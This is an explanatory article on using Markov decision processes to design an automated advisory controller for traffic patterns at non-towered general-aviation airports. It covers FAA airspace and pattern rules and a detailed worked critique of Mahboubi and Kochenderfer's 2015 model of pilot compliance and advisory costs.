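# Markov decision process models of air traffic control and the path toward autonomous control of general aviation

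## Airports without control towers, and what a Markov decision process is

Air traffic controllers on the ground keep aircraft apart and put them in order for takeoff and landing. Most airports in the United States have no controller on the field, either because they never had a tower or because the tower has closed for the night. Pilots there sort out the landing order among themselves, by radio and by sight. Much of this traffic is general aviation, which is all civil flying other than scheduled airline service, including lessons, private trips and business flights in small aircraft. *Predicting Like A Pilot* (Patrikar, Moon and colleagues, 2021) reports that general aviation accounts for more than 90 percent of the roughly 220,000 civil aircraft on the US register.

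A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. The modeler lists the situations that can arise, the actions available in each, the probability of each outcome and its penalty, and a computer works out the best action for every situation. Since about 2010, researchers have used MDPs to design collision-avoidance systems for airliners, to direct simulated traffic and, at Stanford from 2015 on, to sketch an automated controller for airports without towers. The Stanford model, by Mahboubi and Kochenderfer, reduces the traffic around such an airport to 27 locations, most of which come from the routine that pilots already fly.

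### Who keeps aircraft apart

Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe protection against collisions as a series of layers. The first is airspace design, such as having eastbound aircraft cruise at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones. The second is controllers' instructions. Near an airport without a tower, no controller gives them, and pilots have to "see and avoid" other aircraft. The last layer is equipment that detects an imminent collision and tells the pilot how to escape it. US rules require that equipment only on large turbine aircraft, so the pilot of a typical training airplane relies mostly on sight and radio.

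How much a controller does for a pilot also depends on which flight rules the pilot follows. Under instrument flight rules (IFR), the pilot files a flight plan, obtains a clearance and can fly through cloud. Under visual flight rules (VFR), the pilot stays in weather good enough to see other traffic. Controllers separate IFR aircraft from one another throughout controlled airspace. *Chapter 4. Air Traffic Control*, from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, explains that en-route centers exist mainly for IFR flights between airports, while towers keep traffic orderly on and around a single field. VFR pilots get much less help, and the amount varies with the class of airspace. The table follows *Section 2. Controlled Airspace* in the FAA's manual for pilots and omits Class A, the high-altitude layer where everyone flies IFR.

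| Class | Where, roughly | What a VFR pilot needs to enter | Whom controllers separate VFR aircraft from |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Around the busiest airports | A clearance | All aircraft |
| C | Around other busy airports with a tower and radar | Two-way radio contact | IFR aircraft |
| D | Around other airports with a working tower | Two-way radio contact | Nobody |
| E | The remaining controlled airspace | Nothing specific | Nobody |
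| G | Everything left over (uncontrolled) | Nothing specific | Nobody |

In Class D airspace, the tower decides who lands next and clears each aircraft to land, but it offers VFR traffic no separation service, so pilots still have to look out for each other. When such a tower closes, VFR pilots mainly lose the tower's sequencing of landings.

### Around the pattern

Without a controller to sequence them, pilots follow a shared traffic pattern, a rectangular circuit around the runway. An aircraft that departs, circles and lands again first climbs straight ahead after takeoff. Once the aircraft is past the far end of the runway and within 300 feet of pattern altitude, the pilot turns left onto the crosswind leg, at right angles to the runway. Another left turn leads to the downwind leg, which runs parallel to the runway, opposite to the direction of landing, and is usually flown 1,000 feet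 above the field in a propeller aircraft. The pilot starts to descend when alongside the landing end of the runway, and turns left onto the base leg when that end is about 45 degrees behind. The last left turn, finished at least a quarter of a mile from the runway, puts the aircraft on final approach. Arriving pilots join at pattern altitude, entering the middle of the downwind leg at a 45-degree angle.

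These recommendations come from the FAA's advisory circular *Non-Towered Airport Flight Operations* (2023), and few are mandatory. Under the regulation, turns are to the left unless the airport has marked otherwise, and pilots choose how to enter the circuit. The FAA discourages flying straight in to land without joining the circuit, but pilots may do it. Patrikar and colleagues recorded 111 days of traffic at Pittsburgh-Butler, a single-runway field in Pennsylvania. The tracks form clear lobes on each side of the runway, with considerable scatter around them.

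Even the names of the legs are not quite settled. In the circular, the upwind leg is a path parallel to the runway and separate from the climb after takeoff. In *Section 3. Airport Operations* of the FAA's pilots' manual, the upwind leg continues that climb along the extended centerline. Patrikar and colleagues use "upwind" for the climb itself. Pilots cope with these differences, but anyone who wants to turn the pattern into a list of locations has to pick one meaning.

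Pilots also announce their positions and intentions on a radio channel called the common traffic advisory frequency (CTAF). The FAA asks them to start about ten miles out and to call again on entering downwind, base and final and on leaving the runway. Each call begins and ends with the airport's name because nearby airports often share a frequency. An arriving pilot might say "Midwest traffic, Cessna one two three four, ten miles northeast, landing, Midwest," and a few minutes later "Midwest traffic, Cessna one two three four, left downwind for runway one eight, Midwest."

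The FAA tells pilots not to announce their place in the landing queue, as in "number three for landing", because assigning the sequence is a controller's job. At an airport without a tower, nobody has that job, so pilots infer the order from one another's calls and from the right-of-way rules. Under those rules, the lower of two aircraft approaching to land goes first, but it may not use this to cut in front of an aircraft already on final approach.

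The inference can fail. Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports*, transcribed about half an hour of CTAF radio calls at Half Moon Bay, California. A pilot flying circuits announced a plan to turn base behind the traffic on short final, and turned base 40 seconds later. Eleven seconds after that, a pilot two miles out on a straight-in approach warned of having to go around (abandon the landing and climb away) because an aircraft was turning final ahead. The aircraft ahead moved off to the right, and the one on the straight-in approach landed.

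The language model that Darrell and colleagues used to analyze the recording classified this as a right-of-way violation by the pilot in the pattern, and they accept that classification. It seems hasty. The FAA gives straight-in traffic no particular priority over aircraft in the pattern. The transcript also places the straight-in aircraft six miles out and then, half a minute later, ten miles out, so it probably combines two arrivals. If so, the pilot in the pattern may have waited correctly for one aircraft and turned in front of another. A pilot listening in a cockpit would also have to work out how many aircraft were arriving, in less time.

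### Non-towered is not the same as uncontrolled

Pilots used to call these fields "uncontrolled airports", and the FAA still lists the phrase as a common synonym. According to Jetwhine's *Updated AC Reiterates Nontowered Airport Procedures & Responsibilities* (2023), the agency and flight instructors moved to "nontowered" because "uncontrolled" suggested chaos. The older name also causes confusion with uncontrolled airspace, which means Class G. The FAA's *Section 3. Class G Airspace* defines this as airspace the agency has not designated as Class A, B, C, D or E.

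A non-towered airport can be in Class G airspace, often with controlled Class E airspace starting 700 or 1,200 feet above the ground, just below or just above aircraft flying the pattern. It can also be in Class E airspace that extends down to the runway. In Class E, a controller at a distant facility separates IFR arrivals from each other but does not know what is happening in the pattern. At some point in the approach, the controller tells the IFR pilot to switch to the CTAF, and the pilot then has to fit in among VFR aircraft that no controller is separating.

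On a clear day, a pilot with no radio can legally land at an airport without a control tower in Class G airspace, and also in Class E, which is controlled airspace. The federal rule for Class G airports, reproduced in the eCFR's *Operating on or in the vicinity of an airport in Class G*, requires a two-way radio only if the airport has a tower in operation. The pilot must make left turns, or right turns where the airport's markings call for them. The Class E regulation, given in *Operating on or in the Vicinity of an Airport in Class E* on the aviation-training site Angle of Attack, refers back to the Class G rule.

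A few airports have a tower but lie in Class G airspace because they lack weather reporting. A pilot flying there needs a radio or the tower's permission to come without one. In all these cases, the duty to talk depends on whether the airport has a tower, not on the class of airspace. The exception is a small field inside the Class B, C or D area of a larger neighbor, where the neighbor's communication rules apply. When a part-time tower closes for the day, its Class D airspace becomes Class E or Class G, and pilots no longer need a radio.

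At most airports without control towers, pilots would have no legal duty to listen to an automated controller, and the controller would be unable to contact some aircraft.

### How many such airports, and how dangerous

The FAA's *by the numbers* lists 19,633 airports in fiscal 2019, 5,082 public and 14,551 private, and 520 control towers. About 19,100 airports, or 97 percent, therefore had no tower. If every tower was at a public airport, about 4,560 public airports, or 90 percent, had none. The FAA's *Air Traffic By the Numbers* gives the current number of towers as 527.

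Published figures for the share of airports without towers differ mostly because writers divide by different totals. Patrikar and colleagues get 96 percent by counting all of the nearly 20,000 active airports, including private strips. The remaining 4 percent would mean about 800 towers, more than the FAA counts. Another published figure is 92 percent. With 527 towers, it would imply about 6,600 airports, so it can only refer to roughly the public ones. The share of public airports without towers is more useful for a system meant to serve a mixed public, since many private strips have little traffic to control.

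Collision risk is harder to estimate. For jet transports, Katz and colleagues estimate about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, or one every eight or nine years at today's traffic of some 75 million hours a year. Those aircraft fly mostly under control and carry collision-avoidance equipment, so the rate is almost no use for estimating the risk between two trainers in a circuit. Patrikar and colleagues cite FAA figures for 2015 of roughly 36 general-aviation accidents for every airline accident, with 77 percent of the non-fatal ones in the airspace around airports, but these figures cover accidents of every kind and don't account for hours flown. Darrell and colleagues describe many near mid-air collisions at non-towered fields and blame the reliance on pilots choosing to announce themselves. That is consistent with how the system works, but it doesn't provide the collision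 rate needed to estimate how many collisions an automated controller could prevent.

### Automated controller or autonomous aircraft

"Autonomous control of general aviation" can mean either an automated controller or an autonomous aircraft. An automated controller advises or instructs aircraft that people fly. Darrell and colleagues propose one as an added safety layer at non-towered airports. In their design, software could give the pilot a warning worded like a CTAF call, and the pilot would decide how to respond. An autonomous aircraft flies itself. Patrikar and colleagues work toward this by training software to predict, as a pilot does, where the other aircraft in a pattern will go, so that a self-flying aircraft could fit in among them.

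The Stanford model belongs with automated controllers, which have to track every aircraft near the airport but can move them only by persuading their pilots. An autonomous aircraft, by contrast, has full control of itself but has to cope with other aircraft that it cannot direct.

### The Markov decision process

Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, trace the MDP to the 1950s and introduce it with an example that has three states and two actions. Taking action A in state 2 gives a 60 percent chance of moving to state 1 and a 40 percent chance of staying in state 2, and some transitions earn or lose points. Other models in this field have the same parts but many more states.

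A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment. For an aircraft approaching an occupied runway, it might be the number of steps left before landing and whether the runway has cleared. An *action* is a choice available in that state, such as continuing or going around. The *transition probability* $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that the next state is $s'$ if the decision-maker takes action $a$ in state $s$. The *reward* is the number of points gained in that transition. In aviation nearly all the rewards are losses, so it is simpler to define a cost $C(s,a)$ and minimize it. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state.

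The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the situation arose. The modeler chooses what the state includes, so it can include relevant history. For example, if an aircraft that has been on the runway for a minute is more likely to leave soon than one that has just touched down, the modeler can add time on the runway to the state, though this makes the model larger.

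Costs may arrive many steps in the future, and some processes never end. *Discounting* handles both cases by multiplying a cost by a factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, once for each step between it and the present. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a cost 20 steps away counts for about 36 percent of its full value.

Write $V(s)$ for the lowest expected total cost that any policy can achieve from state $s$. The Bellman equation relates the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

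$$V(s) = \min_a \Big[\, C(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

In words, the lowest expected cost from a state is the immediate cost of the best action plus the discounted average of the lowest expected costs from the states it may lead to. The best policy takes the action that minimizes this sum.

Suppose an aircraft is two steps from landing and another aircraft is on the runway. In each step the runway clears with probability 0.6, and once clear it stays clear. The penalty for going around is 30 points at two steps out and 50 at one step out, when the aircraft is lower and the maneuver is more disruptive. Landing on an occupied runway means a collision and a penalty of 1000. The example omits discounting ($\gamma = 1$) because the process is short. The solution starts at the last step and works backwards.

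| Runway occupied, steps to landing | Cost of continuing | Cost of going around | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.4 × 1000 = 400 | 50 | Go around |
| Two | 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 0 = 20 | 30 | Continue |

One step out, continuing carries a 40 percent chance of a collision, so the pilot should go around, and the state has an expected cost of 50. The calculation for the step before needs only that number. Two steps out, continuing has a 40 percent chance of leading to that state and a 60 percent chance of leading to a clear runway and a landing at no cost, so its expected cost is 0.4 × 50 = 20. The best policy is to continue and go around at the next step if the runway is still occupied.

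The policy does better than a fixed plan because the pilot looks again before choosing each action. A pilot who had to commit in advance could go around at once, with an expected penalty of 30, continue one step and then go around regardless (50), or land regardless, which has a 16 percent chance of collision (160). The lowest of these penalties is 30, against 20 for the policy. Katz and colleagues likewise report that, at full scale, methods that fix a trajectory in advance do poorly when the future is highly random, compared with policies produced by dynamic programming, the general name for this backward calculation.

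The answer also depends on the model's inputs. If the probability of the runway clearing at each step were below 0.4, going around early would be better two steps out. Landing without a second look would make sense one step out only if that probability were above 0.95.

Aircraft keep arriving at an airport, so there is no last step from which to work backward. *Value iteration* doesn't need one. It starts with a guess for the value of every state, say zero, puts the guesses into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, takes the results as better guesses and repeats. If an aircraft circled forever with a penalty of 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.9$, successive rounds would give 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on toward the true value of 10, with the error shrinking by a tenth each round. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the guesses converge from any starting point.

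Dynamic programming scales because it doesn't have to list every possible future. Kochenderfer and colleagues estimate that representing an encounter between aircraft may take as many as 10 million states. Their model has more possible trajectories than there are particles in the universe, yet dynamic programming finishes the calculation in about ten minutes on a desktop computer.

The runway example does not specify who carries out the action. An autonomous aircraft goes around by moving its own controls. An automated controller has to radio the pilot, so the transition probabilities must describe the pilot as well as the runway. If the pilot obeys nine times in ten and otherwise continues, a go-around call one step out has an expected cost of 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 400 = 85. Staying silent two steps out then costs 0.4 × 85 = 34, while calling for a go-around at that point costs 0.9 × 30 + 0.1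 × 34 = 30.4, so the early call is now the better choice. A controller that cannot count on the pilot should therefore call sooner, and will send some aircraft around that could have landed.

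## The traffic pattern as a decision process: states, actions, pilot compliance and costs

An automated controller for the traffic pattern needs an estimate of what pilots will do with or without an advisory. *Autonomous Air Traffic Control for Non-Towered Airports* (Mahboubi and Kochenderfer, 2015) builds a complete MDP around such an estimate. In the proposed system, ground sensors would track aircraft near an airport, and a computer would choose short recommendations and transmit them to pilots by radio. Aircraft would need no equipment except a radio, which matters because private owners have objected to the cost of new equipment. Pilots could decline any recommendation and would remain responsible for staying clear of other traffic. The goal is to reduce collisions with few transmissions.

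### Twenty-seven locations

The model divides the airport and its surroundings into 27 locations. In longer labels, an initial L or R means the left or right pattern, while R alone means the runway.

| Part of the airport or pattern | Labels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi area and runway | T, R | 2 |
| Upwind | U1, U2 | 2 |
| Crosswind | LX1, LX2, RX1, RX2 | 4 |
| Downwind | LD0 to LD3, RD0 to RD3 | 8 |
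| Base | LB1, LB2, RB1, RB2 | 4 |
| Final | F0, F1 | 2 |
| Go-around | GO | 1 |
| Departures | LDep, RDep | 2 |
| Arrivals | LArr, RArr | 2 |

Here "upwind" means the climb after takeoff. The numbering suggests a short circuit inside a longer one. An aircraft can turn crosswind early, through LX1, or continue to U2 and turn later, through LX2. It can also turn base early or extend the downwind leg before turning. The main way to open a gap between two aircraft is to send one of them the longer way round.

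A state lists the location of every aircraft. With two aircraft, (R, U2) means aircraft 1 is on the runway and aircraft 2 is on the later part of the climb. Mahboubi and Kochenderfer model four aircraft, each with 27 possible locations, so there are 27⁴ = 531,441 states. A fifth aircraft would make it 14,348,907.

These totals count equivalent arrangements more than once. The model treats all aircraft alike, so (R, U2) and (U2, R) differ only in how the aircraft are numbered. Counting each arrangement once leaves 27,405 states for four aircraft and 169,911 for five.

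All the aircraft move at the same time, once per step, and a step has no fixed length in seconds. The state contains only the aircraft's locations. It leaves out speed, aircraft type, distance flown along a leg, anything the pilot has announced, and whether an aircraft on the runway has just landed or is about to take off.

Mahboubi (2015), in a shorter paper also titled *Autonomous Air Traffic Control for Non-Towered Airports*, describes the problem as a partially observable MDP, in which the controller infers the true state from imperfect observations. The observation model did not exist yet, so Mahboubi solved the ordinary MDP, which assumes that the controller knows every position exactly.

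### One advisory per step

At each step, the system can advise one aircraft to move to a location that can follow its present one, or say nothing. An action is a pair made up of the aircraft's number and the advised location, with (0, ∅) for silence. Mahboubi and Kochenderfer list five actions for the state (R, U2). They specify only the pairs, and the spoken versions below are illustrations.

| Action | What a pilot might hear |
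|---|---|
| (0, ∅) | Nothing |
| (1, T) | "Aircraft 1, leave the runway" |
| (1, U1) | "Aircraft 1, take off" |
| (2, LX2) | "Aircraft 2, turn left crosswind" |
| (2, RX2) | "Aircraft 2, turn right crosswind" |

The system cannot ask an aircraft to leave the pattern, so the two departure locations are excluded and each of four aircraft has 25 possible destinations. Adding the option of silence gives 101 actions, which agrees with the paper's figure of about 100. Very few of these are available in any one state. If each of the four aircraft has two places to go, the system chooses among nine actions, including silence.

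The controller can issue only one advisory per step, so it cannot respond to two conflicts at once. This restriction is reasonable because only one person can talk at a time on a shared radio channel.

### How pilots respond

Suppose an aircraft has *n* possible next locations.

- If the system does not address the pilot, each location has probability 1/*n*.
- If the system addresses the pilot, the location it names has probability α, the cooperation factor. The others share the remaining 1 − α equally.

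Each pilot chooses independently, so the probability of a joint outcome is the product of the pilots' individual probabilities. In the state (R, U2), each of the four outcomes (T, LX2), (T, RX2), (U1, LX2) and (U1, RX2) has probability 0.25 if the controller gives no advice. With α = 0.95, advising aircraft 2 to turn left raises the probability of each outcome with a left turn to 0.475 and lowers that of each outcome with a right turn to 0.025, while aircraft 1 still chooses T or U1 with equal probability.

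The taxi area is an exception because a pilot there generally waits to be called. Without an advisory, the pilot enters the runway with probability 1 − α, so α sets both how reliably the pilot follows advice and how reliably the pilot waits without it. A pilot with α = 0.95 nearly always follows advice and seldom enters the runway uninvited, while one with α = 0 never follows advice and always enters at once. These two traits need not go together in a real pilot.

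α is the probability that a pilot goes to the location named in the advisory, not the share of pilots who are listening. A pilot with two possible next locations and no working radio still goes to the named one half the time by chance, and so has α = 0.5. If a share *p* of pilots hear and obey every advisory and the rest hear nothing, the overall value is (1 + *p*)/2. So α = 0.95 corresponds to 90 percent obedient pilots and 10 percent who can't be reached, and values below 0.5 require pilots who tend to do the opposite of what they hear. With three possible next locations, α is one third when advice has no effect.

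The same example shows a weakness of using one α for every pilot. A pilot in that mixed population who goes the wrong way after an advisory must have no radio, so another call has only an even chance of appearing to work. The model still assigns it a 95 percent chance, because the state doesn't record the ignored call. A yes-or-no marker for each aircraft would record it, but would multiply the number of states by 16, to about 8.5 million.

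### Costs

Written as a cost to minimize, the reward function of Mahboubi and Kochenderfer is

$$C(s,a) = 1000\,c(s) + 10\,t(s) + 1000\,\beta\,m(a)$$

The term $c(s)$ counts collisions, which the model defines as two aircraft occupying the same location. Three aircraft in one location count as two collisions. Aircraft can share the taxi area, a departure location or an arrival location without penalty. The term $t(s)$ is the number of aircraft in the taxi area. Each adds a penalty of 10 points per step, because otherwise the best way to prevent collisions would be to keep every aircraft on the ground. The term $m(a)$ is 1 for an advisory and 0 for silence. The discount factor is 0.95.

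The advisory-cost ratio β is the modeled cost of one advisory divided by the modeled cost of one collision. Mahboubi and Kochenderfer tried 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The model counts a collision when two aircraft are on the same stretch of the pattern, which pilots often manage without harm, so β = 0.5 does not mean that two radio calls are as bad as a mid-air crash. If one such meeting in 10,000 ended in a crash, the cost of an advisory at β = 0.5 would be 1/20,000 of the cost of a crash. The paper gives no such conversion, so β is best treated as a setting for how often the system transmits.

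### Computing the policy

Mahboubi and Kochenderfer solve the model by Gauss-Seidel value iteration, which updates each state's estimated value immediately, so that states later in the same sweep use the new estimate. Suppose an aircraft has to pass through A and B to reach C, where it will meet another aircraft. Ordinary value iteration moves the collision cost back one location per sweep and takes three sweeps to reach A, but Gauss-Seidel needs only one if it updates C, then B, then A.

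The calculation took only six minutes on a single thread of a 1.9 GHz processor because few transitions are possible. Considering every next state for every action would require about 28 trillion terms per sweep. But if each aircraft has two possible next locations, an action leads to only 16 next states, and a sweep over nine actions per state needs about 77 million terms. With a discount factor of 0.95, around 135 sweeps are enough to reduce the initial error a thousandfold.

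By the same count, a fifth aircraft would multiply the computation by 66, turning six minutes into six or seven hours. That is tolerable because the calculation is done only once, producing a table in which the system looks up the current state. Adding more aircraft would soon make the plain method impractical, although merging equivalent states would delay this.

### When an advisory is worth its cost

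A small conflict shows how α and β interact. Aircraft 1 can only go to X next, while aircraft 2 can go to X or Y.

If the system stays silent, aircraft 2 enters X half the time and the model counts a collision. The collision would happen one step from now, so its discounted cost is 0.95 × 1000 = 950, and silence has an expected cost of 475. If the system tells aircraft 2 to take Y, the aircraft still enters X with probability 1 − α. The expected collision cost is then 950(1 − α), and the advisory itself costs 1000β. The reduction in collision cost is

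$$475 - 950(1-\alpha) = 950(\alpha - 0.5)$$

Ignoring later steps, an advisory therefore pays only if β is below 0.95(α − 0.5). At α = 0.95 the limit is 0.4275.

When α is below 0.5, the pilot is more likely to do the opposite of what the advisory recommends, so the best message is to tell aircraft 2 to take X, where the conflict is. This leads to a collision with probability α, which is lower than the probability of 1 − α if aircraft 2 is told to avoid X.

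| α | Better advisory to aircraft 2 | Chance of collision after it | Worth issuing if β is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "X" | 0 | 0.475 |
| 0.25 | "X" | 0.25 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | Neither | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | "Y" | 0.25 | 0.2375 |
| 0.95 | "Y" | 0.05 | 0.4275 |
| 1 | "Y" | 0 | 0.475 |

These limits explain two results that Mahboubi and Kochenderfer found with the full model. At α = 0.5, the best policy is to issue no advisories, since they incur a cost and change nothing. Near α = 0, when the cost of advisories is low, the system prevents collisions about as well as it does near α = 1, by recommending the wrong location to pilots who will do the opposite. The researchers found this surprising at first, and they note that nobody would want such a policy in practice. It arises because the model treats uncooperative pilots as reliably contrary, which makes them as easy to steer as obedient ones.

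In the example, no advisory is worth issuing at β = 0.5, even to a perfectly obedient pilot, but the policies for β = 0.5 and β = 1 do issue advisories. The difference comes from later steps, because the model does not end at a collision and two aircraft that stay together incur the cost again at every step. If X leads both aircraft to the same next location, the cost of the meeting rises from 950 to 1,852.5, and the limit on β at α = 0.95 becomes 0.83. If they share three locations in a row, the limit becomes 1.22. A policy with β = 1 therefore issues no advisory for a brief overlap but does issue one where paths merge for longer, as they do on the way to the runway.

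### Results inside the model

Mahboubi and Kochenderfer first tested the policies on traffic that followed the model exactly. For each pair of α and β, they ran 20 simulations of 1,000 steps from random starting positions and recorded the time to the first collision and the number of collisions. Collisions increased with β and were most frequent at α = 0.5, where the policy issues no instructions.

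The plots label the rate as collisions per thousand steps, on a scale that ends at 0.4, but the values are probably collisions per step. Four aircraft form six pairs, and if the aircraft were spread evenly over the 22 locations where sharing counts as a collision, each pair would coincide about one step in 22. That makes roughly 0.27 collisions per step, far more than 0.4 per thousand. The uncertain units make the absolute numbers hard to use, but comparisons between settings hold either way.

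Mahboubi and Kochenderfer define a *verbosity index*, the fraction of all states in which the policy issues an advisory. The index never exceeds about 0.8, even when the cost assigned to advisories is almost zero, because in some states every aircraft has only one possible next location. The maximum would be about 0.8 if 18 of the 27 locations had a single successor, because all four aircraft would then be in such locations in (2/3)⁴, or about 0.2, of all states. In that case, the system could influence an aircraft at only the other nine locations.

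When α is close to 1, halving the verbosity index raises the number of collisions about tenfold. This is the paper's clearest result on the trade-off between fewer transmissions and safety, although the index is an odd measure of how often the system transmits. It gives every state the same weight, including states with all four aircraft on one leg, which a working system would rarely encounter. An index of 0.4 therefore does not mean that the system transmits in 40 percent of steps.

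Mahboubi and Kochenderfer also tested, within the model, the effect of a wrong estimate of α. With β fixed at 0.5, they computed policies for α = 0, 0.5 and 0.95 and ran each with pilots whose true α was different. The policy for 0.95 led to about as many collisions as the correct policy when the true α was above roughly 0.5, and the policy for 0 did equally well below that.

The small example shows why. If the estimated and true α are both above 0.5, "Y" is the better message, and an error in α affects only the decision whether to transmit. If they fall on opposite sides of 0.5, the system picks the wrong message. A system that assumes pilots will comply and advises "Y" when α is 0.2 raises the chance of a collision from 50 to 80 percent. The comparison also counts only collisions, not advisories, so it misses one penalty for overestimating α. With a true α of 0.6, the advisory in the example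 is worth issuing only if β is below 0.095, and a policy built for α = 0.95 would often transmit to little effect.

The practical question is then whether real pilots comply with a probability safely above 0.5. Mahboubi and Kochenderfer use 0.95 in their later three-dimensional simulation but cite no measurement for it. The nearest large body of data concerns airline crews and TCAS, the collision-avoidance equipment on large aircraft, which tells a crew to climb, descend or otherwise adjust its vertical speed. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management agency, compared these advisories with radar tracks. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?* covers nine million flight hours, in which crews followed 38 percent of the advisories and either ignored or flew opposite to 58 percent. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from IFATCA, the international federation of controllers'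 associations, gives the share of opposite maneuvers as 34 percent. Compliance was markedly better twelve seconds after the advisory, but crews were still flying almost a third of the advisories incorrectly.

Among crews who clearly went one way or the other, the split of 38 to 34 gives an α of about 0.53, almost exactly the value at which advice is useless. The comparison with the traffic pattern is rough. A TCAS advisory demands a vertical maneuver within seconds, and FlightGlobal reports that about half the pilots told to climb or descend did not reach the required vertical speed. A call to extend the downwind leg leaves more time, and the maneuver is routine. However, airline crews train for TCAS advisories, and private pilots would have no training with an automated tower. The study does not give a value of α for the traffic pattern, but it suggests that 0.95 is an optimistic guess.

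### Traffic the model cannot handle

Mahboubi and Kochenderfer note that none of their model's advisories can separate one aircraft on left base from another on right base, when both are about to turn onto the same final approach. They suggest adding S-turns, in which a pilot weaves from side to side to lose time.

The model also makes it hard for the system to prevent the conflict earlier. Suppose two aircraft are level with each other on opposite downwind legs. Each can turn base now or extend, and they will meet on final if both make the same choice. If the system gives no advice, the chance of a match is 50 percent. If it tells the left-hand aircraft to extend and α is 0.95, the chance is still 50 percent (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5), because the right-hand aircraft still chooses evenly. To reduce the chance of a match, the system would have to advise both pilots in the same step, but it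 may address only one.

The model cannot represent some common maneuvers. Arriving aircraft enter through LArr or RArr, so they cannot fly a straight-in approach like the one in the Half Moon Bay conflict. The model also omits short approaches, in which the pilot cuts inside the normal base turn, and departures straight out along the runway line, both of which the FAA describes.

The model also leaves out speed. Every aircraft in the circuit moves on at each step, so a fast one can never catch a slow one ahead of it. *Simple Pattern Traffic Generation for Automated Flight Research in Non-Towered Traffic Patterns*, by Hill, Patterson and Gregory, describes a NASA program that generates artificial traffic for testing self-flying aircraft. The program sets speed and circuit size by aircraft type, because a faster airplane flies a wider pattern.

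The model also omits wind, so aircraft have no reason to change runways. Pilots normally use the runway most nearly aligned with the wind, and when the wind shifts, traffic has to reverse direction. Recording the runway direction would only double the number of states, but it would be harder to model the few minutes when some pilots have switched and others have not.

The model always contains the same four aircraft. One that departs waits in a departure location until it returns, so the model cannot include a fifth aircraft that arrives. With fewer than four aircraft, an operator could enter the missing ones as parked, but the system might then call one of them to the runway.

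The taxi area causes the most trouble because it acts as a sink. An aircraft on the runway that receives no advisory goes to the taxi area half the time, since its only other option is to take off. This applies even to an aircraft that has just come from the taxi area to depart. With α = 0.95, a parked aircraft that receives no advisory returns to the runway with probability 0.05 per step, so it waits 20 steps on average. With α = 1, it never leaves. If a circuit takes about eight steps, an aircraft that never receives an advisory spends more than half its time on the ground at α = 0.95.

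At α = 0.95, a parked aircraft that the system does not call builds up about 103 points of discounted taxi cost before it departs. An immediate call reduces that to about 15. The reduction is at most 88 points, so calling the aircraft is worthwhile only if β is below 0.088. Of the values tried, only 0 and 0.01 are that low. Mahboubi and Kochenderfer likewise observe that their policies encourage aircraft to take the runway when β is low but not when it is higher.

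This complicates the collision results, because a policy with β = 0.5 or 1 leaves parked aircraft where they are, and fewer aircraft in the air means fewer chances to collide. Collisions would probably rise more steeply with β if they were counted per aircraft flying. Mahboubi and Kochenderfer checked flight hours in the three-dimensional simulation but not in these runs. They say that the transitions between runway and taxi area need a better model.

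### Do pilots choose independently and evenly?

The model gives an unadvised pilot at U2 equal chances of a left and a right crosswind turn, which is plainly wrong because the turn direction depends on the airport. The left-turn rule, with its exceptions for marked airports, covers the whole circuit, because the FAA counts an aircraft in the pattern as approaching to land. *TartanAviation* (2024), a collection of images, radio speech and aircraft tracks from two Pennsylvania airports, shows clear left-hand patterns for both directions of the runway at Pittsburgh-Butler. In the Half Moon Bay transcript from Darrell and colleagues, pilots in the circuit announced right turns throughout.

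The advisory (2, RX2) would therefore recommend an illegal turn at most airports. Removing the ten right-hand locations would leave 17 and cut the four-aircraft model to 83,521 states. It would also eliminate the conflict between left base and right base, at least among pilots who follow the rule.

Pilots also announce plans that change the odds of what they will do next. In the same transcript, arriving pilots repeatedly say "full stop", meaning that they will land and leave the runway. The model still gives such an aircraft a 50 percent chance of taking off again. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) points out that methods using only observed tracks miss how pilots coordinate by radio.

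The assumption of independence also fails because pilots arrange themselves around each other. The FAA expects arriving pilots to conform to the traffic already in the pattern, and departing pilots to check, before entering the runway, that nobody is landing. At Half Moon Bay, a pilot turning downwind reported having the traffic ahead in sight, and another told a nearby aircraft, "we'll be going under you." Patrikar and colleagues, whose software predicts aircraft tracks at Butler, show pilots spacing themselves by flying a longer crosswind leg or turning base early. In one of their examples, an arriving aircraft turns away from the pattern to let the others get ahead, and the software fails to predict it.

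This self-separation reduces the value of an advisory. In the example with X and Y, if aircraft 2 would enter X with probability *q* without advice, the saving becomes 950(*q* − (1 − α)). With α = 0.95, the saving is 427.5 points when *q* = 0.5, but only 47.5 when the pilot has seen the conflict and *q* falls to 0.1. Below *q* = 0.05 the saving is negative, which implies that advising the pilot to avoid X makes entering X more likely. This is an artifact of a fixed α, and it would arise constantly at an airport where nearly all pilots turn left without advice.

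Assuming that pilots act independently also understates the effect of an advisory, because everyone on a common frequency hears it. In the example with two aircraft on opposite downwind legs, the model gives a 50 percent chance of a conflict whatever the system says to one of them. But the other pilot would hear the instruction to extend, and if that pilot responded by turning base, the chance of a conflict would drop to 5 percent. The two errors have opposite effects, since real pilots need less help than the model's pilots do, but a single call can influence more of them. The 2015 results don't show which effect is larger.

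Even purpose-built traffic simulators often leave out interactions between aircraft. The NASA program can simulate late base turns, extended downwind legs and entries on any leg, but each aircraft flies its track without regard to the others. The user can impose spacing afterward by shifting the starting times. This approach is adequate for producing test traffic but less suited to estimating how many conflicts an adviser would prevent.

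*Automated air traffic control for non-towered airports* (Mahboubi, 2016), the doctoral thesis that followed, replaces the assumed behavior with a model of the pattern learned from radar recordings. Such recordings can correct the split between left and right and the share of landings that end in the taxi area, but they do not show how a pilot reacts to an automated adviser, because none of the recorded pilots had one.

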